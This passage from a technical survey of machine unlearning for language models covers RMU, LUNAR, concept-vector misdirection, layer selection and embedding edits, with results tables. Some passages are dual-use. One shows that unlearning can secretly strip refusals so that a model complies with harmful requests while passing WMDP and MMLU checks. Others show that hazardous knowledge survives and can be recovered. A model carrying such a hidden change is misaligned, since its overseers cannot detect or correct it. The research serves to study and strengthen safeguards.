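The target in the example is four times as long as the original hidden state. In models such as Llama and Zephyr, each part of a layer rescales its input to a standard length, processes it, and adds the result to the unscaled vector. Suppose training has added $(12, 16)$ to the original $(4, -3)$, giving $(16, 13)$, with length 20.6. When the next layer scales this back to length 5, the original content shrinks to about $(0.97, -0.73)$, a quarter of its former length. Most of the layer's rescaled input is now a constant that carries no information about the text.

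A longer vector is also harder for later layers to correct. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the hidden state, the state turns by 11 degrees if its length is 5, but by only 3 degrees if its length is 20.

Hidden states usually get longer with depth, because each layer adds to them. If the state at a deeper layer were $(32, -24)$, with length 40, a target of length 20 would be shorter than the state it was meant to greatly exceed. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, found this problem in Zephyr-7B when they kept $c$ at 6.5 and applied RMU at each layer from the third to the last. At layers 3 to 10, the hidden states of forget text started out shorter than 6.5 and grew towards it, and RMU worked. At layers 11 to 31, they started out longer than 6.5 and hardly changed in length during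 training, and RMU was ineffective.

The loss still has its minimum at $c\,u$ in those deeper layers, yet training stalls. A likely reason is that the three trained layers can only add to the vector that arrives from the frozen layers below. They can lengthen the states of forget text by adding the same vector to every token, but to shorten them they'd have to cancel a different long vector for each token.

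Huu-Tien and colleagues propose adaptive RMU, which replaces the fixed target with

$$\beta\, \| h_0(t) \|\, u,$$

so that the target's length is always $\beta$ times that of the original hidden state. With $\beta = 4$, the target length would be 20 for the state of length 5 and 160 for the state of length 40. They used $\beta = 5$ in their main experiments. At layers 11 to 31, adaptive RMU brought accuracy on the biology questions 15.6 points lower than RMU did, on average, and accuracy on the cybersecurity questions 9.6 points lower.

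Adaptive RMU's advantage is less clear at layer 7, where ordinary RMU already works. It reduced biology accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for RMU, but it also reduced MMLU accuracy to 55.0%, compared with 56.8%. Huu-Tien and colleagues' tests of RMU show that a larger $c$ lowers both scores, so adaptive RMU may simply be acting like RMU with a larger $c$ at this layer. Its main benefit is that a developer can try different layers without searching for a new $c$ at each one, though $\beta$ still needs tuning.

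### Results on WMDP and TOFU

The 2024 results made RMU a standard baseline. The table shows percent accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. It also shows scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. LLMU is Yao and colleagues' gradient-ascent method, including its added terms. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to diverge from the original on forget text. SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set.

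| Model and method | MMLU | MT-Bench | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 58.1 | 7.33 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 57.1 | 7.10 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 40.7 | 5.48 | 50.2 | 35.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 51.2 | 1.43 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 44.7 | 1.00 | 59.5 | 39.5 |
| Yi-34B, original | 72.6 | 7.65 | 75.3 | 49.7 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 70.6 | 7.59 | 30.7 | 29.0 |
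| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 68.2 | 8.30 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 67.1 | 8.17 | 34.0 | 30.8 |

RMU brought all three models close to chance on both subjects and lowered their average MMLU accuracy by at most two points, though accuracy fell much more in neighbouring subjects such as virology. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on chemistry, which Li and colleagues did not try to remove, stayed at 45.8%. The forgetting extended to 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after RMU.

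The gap between RMU and the other methods is large, but those methods were not its closest competitors. The comparison did not include plain gradient difference or NPO, and SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classifiers. Li and colleagues suggest that SCRUB may have done badly because it works poorly without most of the relevant training data.

In a more recent paper, *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the missing baselines on TOFU, using three Llama models that had to forget 20 of the 200 invented authors. In the table, the first number in each pair is forget quality, where anything above 0.05 passes. The second is utility, which they measure by word overlap with the right answers, so it isn't comparable with the TOFU utility scores in earlier sections. LUNAR is a variant of misdirection that steers the model towards saying it cannot answer.

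| Model | GradDiff | NPO | RMU | LUNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.00 / 0.94 | 0.04 / 0.94 | 0.16 / 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00 / 0.48 | 0.00 / 0.69 | 0.10 / 0.87 | 0.37 / 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00 / 0.50 | 0.00 / 0.46 | 0.03 / 0.74 | 0.11 / 0.55 |

Apart from Kim and colleagues' own method, RMU had the highest utility on all three models, tying with NPO on the largest, but it passed the forget-quality test on only one. Kim and colleagues' method had better forget quality than RMU on every model, with the same utility on the largest and higher utility on the other two. Newer methods have also outperformed RMU on WMDP. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports that, on Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, its method had lower accuracy than RMU on both WMDP subjects and slightly higher accuracy on MMLU.

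### Lower confidence

Huu-Tien and colleagues explain RMU's wrong and nonsensical answers by a loss of confidence. They assume that training has succeeded, so that every forget token's hidden state at layer $\ell$ is $c\,u + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small random noise with variance $\eta$ in each entry. Let $g$ stand for all the later layers and $W$ for the final matrix that turns a hidden state into logits. Because the noise is small, a first-order approximation gives

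$$W g(c\,u + \epsilon) \approx W g(c\,u) + W J \epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at $c\,u$. The logits therefore follow a normal distribution with mean $W g(c\,u)$ and covariance $\eta\, W J J^{\top} W^{\top}$.

The mean doesn't depend on the prompt, so the model gives every forget prompt roughly the same logits, plus noise. The proposition doesn't prove that the model is less confident, because it allows the mean logits to be close together or far apart. If $W g(c\,u)$ were $(1.0, 0.8, 0.7)$ for three tokens, their probabilities would be 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. If it were $(9, 0, 0)$, the model would be almost certain of the first token on every forget prompt.

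As evidence that RMU lowers the model's confidence, Huu-Tien and colleagues gave Zephyr-7B 3,260 WMDP questions, had it generate 30 tokens for each, and recorded the highest logit at every token. After RMU, these values were lower and more tightly clustered. The clustering fits the prediction that all forget prompts produce similar logits. The lower values are weaker evidence, because probabilities depend on the differences between logits, which can stay the same when the highest logit falls.

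The low confidence that RMU produces may also differ from ordinary uncertainty. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) used unlearning to make a model unsure about easy questions. They then trained a small classifier to detect that uncertainty from hidden states, and applied it to the original model to predict which of its answers were right. In a trial on Llama-3.2-3B, a classifier trained after RMU scored 0.68 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. This was no better than a classifier trained on the original model, which scored 0.69, while one trained after gradient ascent scored 0.75. The trial used one setting of each method and 400 questions, so the evidence is weak.

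The same analysis helps explain why an automated attack failed against RMU. Li and colleagues used gradients to search for text that, when added to a prompt, makes a model answer. On two test questions, the attack broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500. Huu-Tien and colleagues point out that if every forget prompt leads to $c\,u$, changing a word has almost no effect on the output, so the gradients barely guide the search. The attack could therefore fail even if the knowledge were still in the weights, which makes its failure weaker evidence of forgetting than it first seemed.

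### An added vector

Comparing Zephyr-7B's hidden states before and after RMU suggests that RMU may simply have trained the model to add a large junk vector in hazardous contexts, and changed little in other contexts. On hazardous prompts, the two versions' hidden states agree through the early layers. From the layer where the loss was applied onward, they differ sharply, and the unlearned model's hidden states suddenly become much longer. Li and colleagues' own measurements on Yi-34B fit this explanation. Hidden states for the forget text grew rapidly after about 200 training steps, while those for harmless text on related subjects stayed close to their original length.

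Removing the junk vector only partly restores the original model, so RMU must also do something else. The model becomes mostly coherent again on hazardous prompts, and it regains about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on biology questions and 45% on cybersecurity questions. Much of the knowledge was therefore still in the weights. The remaining loss may have occurred because training redirected neurons that once helped to answer these questions so that they now produce junk, but early attempts to confirm this were inconclusive.

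Li and colleagues had tested for hidden knowledge with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the hidden states at each layer. The probes did only slightly better than chance. The two results are compatible, because a probe can detect only what the model computes for a given prompt. If the junk vector keeps later layers from retrieving a fact, the answer may never appear in the hidden states, even though the weights needed to produce it are intact.

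The two accounts are also compatible. A large constant vector explains why the logits are similar for all forget prompts, and the partial recovery shows that similar logits do not mean the knowledge is gone.

### Aiming at selected features

A random target changes every entry of the hidden state, including those that harmless text relies on. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, try to concentrate the change on entries that are more active for forget text. Their method, SRMU, gives each entry a score. In the version that worked best, the score is

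$$\log\left(1 + \frac{v_f}{v_r}\right),$$

where $v_f$ and $v_r$ are the entry's average values on forget and retain text. (The full formula adds a tiny number to $v_r$ to avoid division by zero.) The method divides all the scores by the largest one, gives each a random sign and multiplies by a constant to get the target.

If two entries average 3 and 1 on forget text and both average 1 on retain text, their scores are 1.39 and 0.69, which scale to 1 and 0.5. With plus and minus signs, respectively, and a constant of 20, the target is $(20, -10)$. An entry with a score near zero gets a target near zero, not its original value, so SRMU still changes unimportant entries on forget text.

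Chen and colleagues tested it on Zephyr-7B with two retain sets: Wikipedia text and harmless text from the same fields as the forget set. The table gives the average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions, followed by MMLU accuracy. The original model scored 54.7 on the biology and cybersecurity questions and 58.5 on MMLU.

| Retain text | RMU | Adaptive RMU | SRMU |
|---|---|---|---|
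| Wikipedia | 28.4 / 56.9 | 26.0 / 55.0 | 27.2 / 57.1 |
| Same fields | 44.8 / 51.9 | 43.5 / 51.2 | 37.7 / 52.5 |

The methods differ very little when the retain set is Wikipedia text. When it is text from the same fields as the forget set, RMU forgets far less, as the compromise formula suggests for similar forget and retain states. MMLU accuracy also falls, probably because nothing in the retain set now protects general knowledge. SRMU forgets more than RMU under these conditions, but accuracy on the forget topics stays well above chance and MMLU accuracy drops by six points.

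Chen and colleagues conclude that both the scores and the random signs are necessary, but their tests support the need for the scores more strongly. Removing the scores lowered MMLU accuracy to 51.7%. Keeping the scores but replacing the signs with random numbers between 0 and 1, as in RMU, barely changed the results (27.6% on WMDP and 56.7% on MMLU).

### Aiming at an admission of ignorance

LUNAR replaces the meaningless target with one that should produce a sensible reply. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, start with prompts that the model already declines to answer, such as harmful requests or questions about imaginary countries. They compute the average hidden state for these prompts and subtract the average for the forget set:

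$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{decline}} - \bar{h}_{\text{forget}}.$$

Training then moves each forget token's state from $h_0(t)$ to $h_0(t) + r$ and keeps retain tokens' states where they were. If the two averages were $(-2, 6)$ and $(4, -1)$, $r$ would be $(-6, 7)$, and a forget token's state at $(4, -3)$ would move to $(-2, 4)$.

RMU sends the hidden states of all forget tokens to one point, whereas LUNAR shifts them all by the same amount, which preserves the differences between them. The model can still use those differences in its reply. Shen and colleagues asked a Llama-2-7B model for the date of a contract between two invented companies. After LUNAR, the model named both companies and said it could not determine the date. After gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO, it gave a wrong date. But because LUNAR preserves the differences, much of the original information could survive in the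 shifted states.

LUNAR trains only one matrix, the last one in the feedforward part of a single layer. The layer's feedforward output is a linear function of that matrix, so the problem reduces to ordinary least squares. If the rows of $H$ are the inputs to the matrix and the rows of $A$ are the desired outputs, the solution is

$$W = (H^{\top} H + \mu I)^{-1} H^{\top} A,$$

where $\mu$ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. Shen and colleagues use gradient descent in practice because it is cheaper, but the formula shows that training has a definite end point.

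The LUNAR paper reports that, on a set of questions about invented contracts, the method's combined score for forgetting and retention was 2.9 to 11.7 times better than earlier methods' scores. The score treats zero word overlap with the forgotten answer as ideal. This favours a model that refuses to answer, because a refusal usually shares very little with the right answer, while a wrong date can share characters or words with the right one.

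A retrained model doesn't necessarily decline to answer, either. In the contract example, it also made up a date. LUNAR's goal is therefore somewhat different from matching a retrained model, though many users would prefer it. LUNAR's passing forget-quality scores on TOFU don't contradict this, because that test compares the probabilities of prewritten answers and doesn't examine what the model would generate.

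### Aiming at a concept

If almost any long vector can suppress the forgotten knowledge, a developer can choose one that also does something else. Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested this with vectors that represent concepts such as truthfulness or refusal. To find one, they train a simple classifier to separate the hidden states of prompts that have the concept from those of prompts that don't, and use its weights, scaled to length 1, as the concept vector $v$. The target for a forget token is then

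$$h_0(t) + c\,v.$$

They also tried the opposite, training the model to remove the component along $v$ from each forget state. The forget set was WMDP's biology and cybersecurity text, and the retain set was Wikipedia text. The table shows how behaviour on unrelated tasks changed, in percent.

| Concept and model | Measure | Original | Random vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness added, Zephyr-7B | Right answers on a test of common misconceptions | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
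| Positive sentiment added, Zephyr-7B | Negative reviews labelled correctly | 82.5 | 77.1 | 43.9 |
| Naming capitals added, Mistral-7B | Capitals given without being asked for them | 11.9 | 7.7 | 70.4 |
| Refusal added, Llama-3-8B | Harmless requests refused | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal removed, Llama-3-8B | Harmful requests refused | 98.1 | 98.1 | 1.9 |

Adding a concept vector worked about as well for unlearning as adding a random one. Zephyr-7B's average WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 28.2% with the truthfulness vector and to 25.6% with a random vector, and its MMLU accuracy fell by about three points in both cases. Some concept vectors lowered MMLU accuracy more. One that represents having seen five worked examples lowered it from 71.8% to 58.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and left WMDP accuracy at 41.6%, but raised the model's score on school maths problems from 10.1% to 47.2%.

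A random vector works as a neutral comparison because it is nearly perpendicular to any given concept. Huu-Tien and colleagues prove that if the vector is equally likely to point in any direction, the size of its cosine with a concept vector exceeds $\epsilon$ with a probability of at most

$$2\, e^{-(d-1)\epsilon^2/2},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, provided that $\epsilon$ is not too small. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance of a cosine beyond 0.05 in either direction is therefore at most about 1.2%. This also explains why removing the part of a hidden state that lies along a random vector usually has little effect, since that part is tiny.

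The random vector must stay fixed, however. If every update draws a new vector $u$ with an average of zero, the expected forget loss is

$$\| h(t) - h_0(t) \|^2 + c^2,$$

which is lowest when the hidden state doesn't move at all. In the experiment, drawing a new vector at each step left WMDP accuracy at 53.1%, while a fixed vector brought it down to 26.5%.

These side effects could be useful, but they are also risky. Someone could remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model and, in the same training run, make it comply with other harmful requests. A developer who checked only WMDP and MMLU might not notice the second change. Huu-Tien and colleagues also concede that their methods may mask knowledge instead of erasing it.

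Misdirection also changed the model's behaviour well outside the forget set, on film reviews and harmless everyday requests that have little to do with pathogens or malware. This is presumably because the Wikipedia text did not keep the hidden states for those inputs from changing. Even a random vector can have this effect. In one run on Mistral-7B, the model labelled 90% of positive reviews correctly before misdirection and could not give a valid label to 93% of them afterwards.

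## Choosing which layers to change

Gradient difference normally updates every weight in a model, whereas RMU updates parts of only three layers. Many researchers have tried to improve unlearning by choosing which layers or individual weights to update. Their results are hard to compare, partly because "intervening on a layer" can mean three different things.

### Three meanings of intervening on a layer

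A method can compute its loss from the hidden states of a chosen layer. It can update only the weights of chosen layers. Or it can skip training and alter a layer's activations each time the model runs.

| Method | Source of the loss | Weights that may change | Alters activations at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Output probabilities | All, or adapters | No |
| GradDiff with upper layers frozen | Output probabilities | Lower layers | No |
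| RMU | Hidden states at layer ℓ | Feedforward parts of layers ℓ−2 to ℓ | No |
| LUNAR | Feedforward output of one layer | One matrix in that layer | No |
| Activation edit | None needed | None | Yes |

Where the developer computes the loss limits which layers training can change. If the loss is computed from the output of layer 7, the weights of layer 8 don't affect it, so their gradient is zero and training doesn't change them. A loss on the model's final output depends on every layer, so the developer can choose to freeze any of them.

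RMU computes its loss from activations, but it produces an ordinary set of new weights. Subtracting RMU's junk vector from the hidden states is an activation edit. It leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the edit.

*UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) uses activations only to choose which weights to edit, although it calls its method an activation intervention. The method runs the forget images through an image classifier, finds the internal units that respond most strongly, and shrinks the weights leading into and out of them.

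### The argument for a local update

*SIMU* (2025) describes the usual approach of finding the parts of the model that matter most for the forget set and updating only those. The reasoning is that a model stores a given fact in particular places, so training only those places should remove the fact without damaging the model's other knowledge.

Choosing layers by searching for where a fact is stored can fail in several ways. The fact may be spread over many weights. The search may find parts of the model that use the fact to produce an answer but don't store it. Even if the search does find where the fact is stored, that may be a poor place to edit.

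Training fewer weights may also protect a model simply because less of it can change. A fair test therefore needs a control that trains the same number of weights elsewhere in the model.

### Finding where the knowledge is

Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used causal tracing to look for the layers that store facts. They worked with OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, which the organisers of an unlearning contest had fine-tuned on the material to forget and the material to keep. For 125 questions about invented people's personal details, they first recorded the model's hidden states when it answered correctly. They then added noise to the embeddings of the person's name, which made the model answer wrongly, and restored the original hidden state at one token and layer at a time, keeping the noise elsewhere. Restoring states in layers 0 to 5 brought back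 the right answer, so they concluded that those layers store the facts.

One weakness of such tests, as Kim and colleagues point out, is that the model receiving the restored state already stores the fact. The restored state might contain only the person's identity, which later layers use to look up the answer.

To avoid this, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all the fictitious authors in TOFU and another on all but ten of them. At each token of an answer about those ten, they copied the hidden state at one layer from the first model into the second and let the second finish the computation. The second model predicted 61% of these tokens on its own, presumably because many are ordinary words, and all of them with the copied states.

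A state copied from the last layer would give the right token almost automatically, so the earliest layer from which copying works is more informative. That layer varied widely from token to token, which means no single layer marks the point where the answer is ready. The test also doesn't identify which weights produced the answer, since they could be in any layer up to that point.

### Training only the lower layers

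Agrawal and Huang trained layers 0 to 5 with a GradDiff loss and froze the layers above. After each pass over the data, they recalculated the retain weight as

$$\lambda = 0.3 \times 6^{\Delta L} + 0.8,$$

where $\Delta L$ is the rise in the retain loss since the first pass. They rounded the result and kept it within fixed limits. With no rise, $\lambda$ is 1.1, and with a rise of 1, it is 2.6.

The table compares different choices of which weights to change in the 7B model, with results after eight passes. The first number in each pair measures how much of a text the model reproduces, and the second measures how often it answers questions correctly.

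| Weights trained | Forget set | Retain set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.74 / 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Layers 0–5 | 0.24 / 0.15 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Layers 0–5, attention only | 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Layers 0–5, feedforward only | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.95 / 0.84 | 0.48 |

Freezing the upper layers preserved far more of the retain set but somewhat reduced forgetting. It barely helped the MMLU score, which started at 0.51. Agrawal and Huang did not train any other group of six layers, so the gain could come mainly from training fewer weights rather than from which layers were trained.

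Agrawal and Huang's entry came second in the contest's 1B track, with an overall score of 0.652 against the winner's 0.688. They report that it kept 88% of the original MMLU accuracy. That figure means little, because accuracy only fell from about 27% to 24.3%, and guessing gives 25%. The 7B model started well above chance, and its accuracy fell from 50.9% to 27.5%. They suspect that their method overfitted the contest's final dataset, which was about twice the size of the public one.

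### One layer and one gradient

Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, did include a control for location. Their method, SLUG, computes the forget and retain gradients once, at the original weights. It then gives each layer $l$ two scores:

$$\text{importance} = \frac{|g_{f,l}|}{|w_l|}, \qquad \text{alignment} = \frac{g_{f,l} \cdot g_{r,l}}{|g_{f,l}|\,|g_{r,l}|},$$

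where $w_l$ is the layer's weights and $g_{f,l}$ and $g_{r,l}$ are the parts of the two gradients that belong to it. A good layer has high importance and low alignment, so that changing it affects the forget set strongly and the retain set weakly.

Suppose three layers have importance scores of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02 and alignments of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20. SLUG discards the third because it has lower importance and higher alignment than the second. The first two remain candidates because each is better than the other on one score. SLUG moves a candidate layer along its forget gradient and finds the step size by binary search, checking the results on a small validation set.

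Cai and colleagues tested SLUG on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, by making it forget chosen celebrities. Before unlearning, CLIP identified them 73% of the time. That accuracy fell to zero in every row below. The remaining columns show percent accuracy on ordinary objects and on celebrity faces.

| Layers changed | Objects | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 60.1 | 61.4 |
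| Layer chosen by SLUG | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| Most important layer | 21.0 | 42.0 |
| Layer with lowest alignment | 31.1 | 54.2 |
| Random layer | 33.4 | 52.9 |
| All layers | 59.7 | 53.7 |

The choice of layer clearly matters when only one can change. But changing one badly chosen layer did much more harm than changing all of them, probably because a single layer's weights must change a lot to produce the same forgetting. SLUG chooses layers by the predicted effect of an update, so its success does not show that the chosen layer stores the knowledge. Cai and colleagues did not test SLUG on text-only language models and do not claim that it erases knowledge completely.

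### Two ways of locating a fact

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) gives stronger evidence that location matters in language models. It compares two ways of locating a fact within a model. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing, selects the components with the largest effect on the answer. Fact lookup selects feedforward layers that add the fact to the hidden state for later layers to use.

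For facts about which sport an athlete plays, the lookup layers were taken to be those where the accuracy of probes predicting the sport from the hidden states rose sharply. The comparison used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The number of trainable weights was the same for the two approaches and for a random selection of components.

In the main test, the researchers trained each model to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They then retrained it on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested it on the other half. The model recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts when the edited layers had been chosen by output tracing, but about 20% when they had been chosen by fact lookup. Editing the lookup layers also led the model to give the new answer on multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than the other approaches did.

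A possible explanation is that probes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after edits based on output tracing. The training had changed how the model turned the fact into an answer but left the fact available. Muizz and colleagues saw something similar in an image classifier, where weakening units in the last block reduced accuracy on a forgotten class to zero but left the class detectable in the features just before the output.

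Output tracing often did no better than training the whole model, which is a reason to doubt causal tracing as a guide to choosing layers. However, the evidence for fact lookup's advantage under retraining comes only from the task of forgetting every athlete in a sport, where retraining on half of the athletes naturally taught the models the answer for the rest. On a second dataset of miscellaneous facts, retraining recovered almost nothing with any approach.

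Most of these tests also replace a fact with a chosen alternative, which gives training a definite target that GradDiff lacks. For tests that only removed facts, Guo and colleagues used a loss based on $\log(1-p)$ instead of gradient ascent, where $p$ is the probability of the true answer. The loss's gradient with respect to the true token's logit is proportional to $p$, so it shrinks as the model forgets.

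### A different layer for each input

Kim and colleagues' method, TULIP, chooses a layer for each input, because the answer becomes available at different depths for different inputs. It uses the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate hidden state by the model's final output matrix to show which token ranks highest at that layer. TULIP picks the earliest layer from which the true token remains the top-ranked one. If the true token were "fiction" and the top tokens at six successive layers were "the", "fiction", "romance", "fiction", "fiction" and "fiction", it would pick the fourth layer.

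At that layer, the forget loss is the squared cosine between the normalised hidden state and the true token's row of the output matrix. If the state were $(3, 4)$ and the row $(1, 0)$, the cosine would be 0.6 and the loss 0.36. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the two vectors are at right angles, whereas gradient ascent has no such end point. A retain term keeps the hidden states of retain text close to their original values at every layer.

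Kim and colleagues also applied other methods' losses at the layers TULIP selected. The table shows forget quality, then utility, for unlearning ten TOFU authors from Llama-3.1-8B. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model's probabilities.

| Loss | Original method | At TULIP's layers |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.000000004 / 0.797 | 0.0001 / 0.944 |
| NPO | 0.394 / 0.859 | 0.545 / 0.945 |
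| SimNPO | 0.003 / 0.875 | 0.112 / 0.940 |
| RMU | 0.088 / 0.942 | 0.394 / 0.937 |

For the three output losses, utility rose to about 0.94, close to the retrained model's. GradDiff still failed the forget-quality test by a wide margin, so choosing better layers preserved utility but did not give the loss a sensible target. Each result comes from a single run.

For those three losses, the change also affects two of the three choices. It moves the loss from the output to an intermediate layer, which stops gradients from reaching the layers above, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Using the original output loss while freezing the same upper layers would show how much of the gain comes from leaving those layers unchanged.

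With TULIP's own loss, choosing a layer for each input gave better forget quality than using any one fixed layer. Applying the loss a few layers before or after the chosen one worsened forget quality.

### Editing the input embeddings

Most of these methods don't change the token embeddings. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) argues that the embeddings also hold knowledge about a concept, and that this knowledge can help a model relearn what other methods removed.

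Their method, EMBER, approximates each embedding as a weighted sum of shared directions called features. Each feature may appear in only a small share of the tokens. EMBER keeps the features that are much stronger in tokens from text about the concept than in tokens from neutral text, and has a language model check that they fit the concept. It then subtracts them:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in C} y_{i,t}\, z_i,$$

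where $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $C$ is the set of concept features, $z_i$ is a feature, $y_{i,t}$ is its amount in the token and $\delta$ sets the strength of the edit. If "Hogwarts" were 2 parts of a Harry Potter feature and 0.5 parts of a feature for schools, an edit with $\delta = 1$ would leave only the school part. This is a direct change to the weights, with no gradient steps.

Suslik and colleagues added EMBER to RMU and to CRISP, which trains a model to suppress internal features linked to a concept. They averaged results over 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War. The table shows percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased concept, before and after further training on a few paragraphs about it. The original Llama model scored 84.4 and the original Gemma model scored 73.3, while random guessing would score 25.

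| Model and method | Without EMBER | With EMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 22.8 → 70 | 22.2 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP | 36.9 → 76 | 26.9 → 52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 43.4 → 56 | 29.9 → 47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CRISP | 32.9 → 55 | 29.2 → 42 |

The largest improvement, described in the paper as a 33% cut in regained accuracy, is the relative fall in RMU's accuracy on Llama after relearning, from 70 to 47. The number of points added by relearning falls from 47 to 25. For RMU on Gemma, that number rises from 13 to 17, and EMBER ends with lower accuracy only because it started lower.

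The direction of the edit matters. EMBER alone lowered Llama's accuracy on the concepts to 45.8%, while random noise in the same token embeddings left it at 76.9%. The damage mainly affects words specific to the concept. After unlearning Valentine's Day, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose but fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. The edits also change only English tokens, so the concept might remain accessible in another language.

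### When the storage place is known

None of these experiments can check whether a method finds the weights that store a fact, because nobody knows which weights those are in an ordinary model. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) solved this by choosing the weights in advance. It trained OLMo models on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups, and let each group's data update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three supplied the retain set.

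After unlearning, each method was scored on how well its weight changes distinguished the weights that truly stored the forget set from all others, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. On email addresses in the 1B model, SimNPO suppressed the answers almost as well as any method but scored only 0.515. GradDiff confined to the true storage weights scored 0.915, though a high score was almost guaranteed because it could change only those weights. It also forgot well, preserved the retain set, and leaked the fewest addresses after fine-tuning on other people's data. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, SimNPO resisted this fine-tuning attack equally well.

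The result suggests that a crude loss can work well when applied to the right weights. But Boglioni and colleagues did not compare it with GradDiff on all the weights, or on an equal number of wrong ones, so it remains unclear how much choosing the right weights helps. Their storage pattern is also artificial. It scatters each person's details over individual weights throughout most of the network, so no choice of whole layers could match it. They acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories so locally.

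### Storage place and best place to edit

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, tested whether the best place to edit a fact is where it is stored. They taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts through known sets of weights, either the model's own weights or a LoRA adapter. They located the facts almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. They then tried to remove 36 facts with NPO, editing each set of weights in turn. Editing the weights that stored the fact worked better for only 17 of them.

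Editing the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts. If about half the facts were stored in each place, one would therefore expect the storage place to be the better place to edit in about half the cases. The experiment refutes the general rule that a fact is best edited where it is stored, but it compares only two places, one of which had a large advantage.

Qian and colleagues instead choose weights by the predicted effect of the first update. For each group of weights, they estimate how much the update would help forgetting, subtract the larger of two kinds of predicted damage, and divide the result by how much the update would disturb unrelated behaviour. A group with a predicted benefit of 0.5, damages of 0.1 and 0.2, and a disturbance of 0.3 would score $(0.5 - 0.2)/0.3 = 1$. Late in the run, the method can replace up to a tenth of the chosen groups if a short trial suggests this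 would help.

They compared this method with ten others on data derived from TOFU, allowing each to change about six million weights. They scored each method on forgetting minus damage. The table shows how far six of the ten scored below this method and where each ranked among the ten.

| Selection method | Gap with NPO | Gap with SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRAIL (gradients) | 0.002 (1st) | 0.001 (2nd) |
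| Fisher ratio, as in FILA | 0.003 (2nd) | −0.001 (1st) |
| Random | 0.005 (3rd) | 0.007 (3rd) |
| Storage score | 0.033 (5th) | 0.162 (8th) |
| Projected Causal | 0.111 (9th) | 0.132 (5th) |
| WAGLE (weight attribution) | 0.136 (10th) | 0.298 (10th) |

Changing only the forget loss reversed the order of some methods. The storage score clearly beat Projected Causal with NPO but lost to it with SimNPO. The same three methods stayed on top under both losses, and WAGLE stayed last. When Qian and colleagues applied their own scoring under each loss, the two sets of chosen weights shared only about a quarter of their members.

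Random selection came third both times, only slightly behind the new method and ahead of seven methods designed to find the right weights. Much of the benefit credited to careful selection may therefore come from limiting how many weights can change.

The ranking was even less stable with GradDiff, which they tested on LACUNA's 7B model. Projected Causal beat their method on average across four kinds of personal data, mainly because of its results on birth cities. Without birth cities, their method had a tiny lead, which disappeared when they repeated the runs with new random seeds.

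## Collateral damage to retained knowledge

Collateral damage is the loss of knowledge or ability that a retrained model would have kept. If a model answers 90% of the questions on some subject correctly before unlearning and 70% afterwards, and a retrained model would answer 85%, the collateral damage is 15 points, not 20, because retraining would also have lost the other 5. Dolgova and Stich (2026) measure damage this way in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, one example at a time.

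Oddly, the definition excludes the loss of a harmless fact that the model could infer only from forgotten ones. Suppose the model can date a town's bridge only because the forget set says that Carmen Montenegro moved there in 1966, the year the bridge opened. The date is not private, and someone might want to know it. But a retrained model wouldn't have it, so losing it is not collateral damage. The same loss would count if one retained document gave the date.

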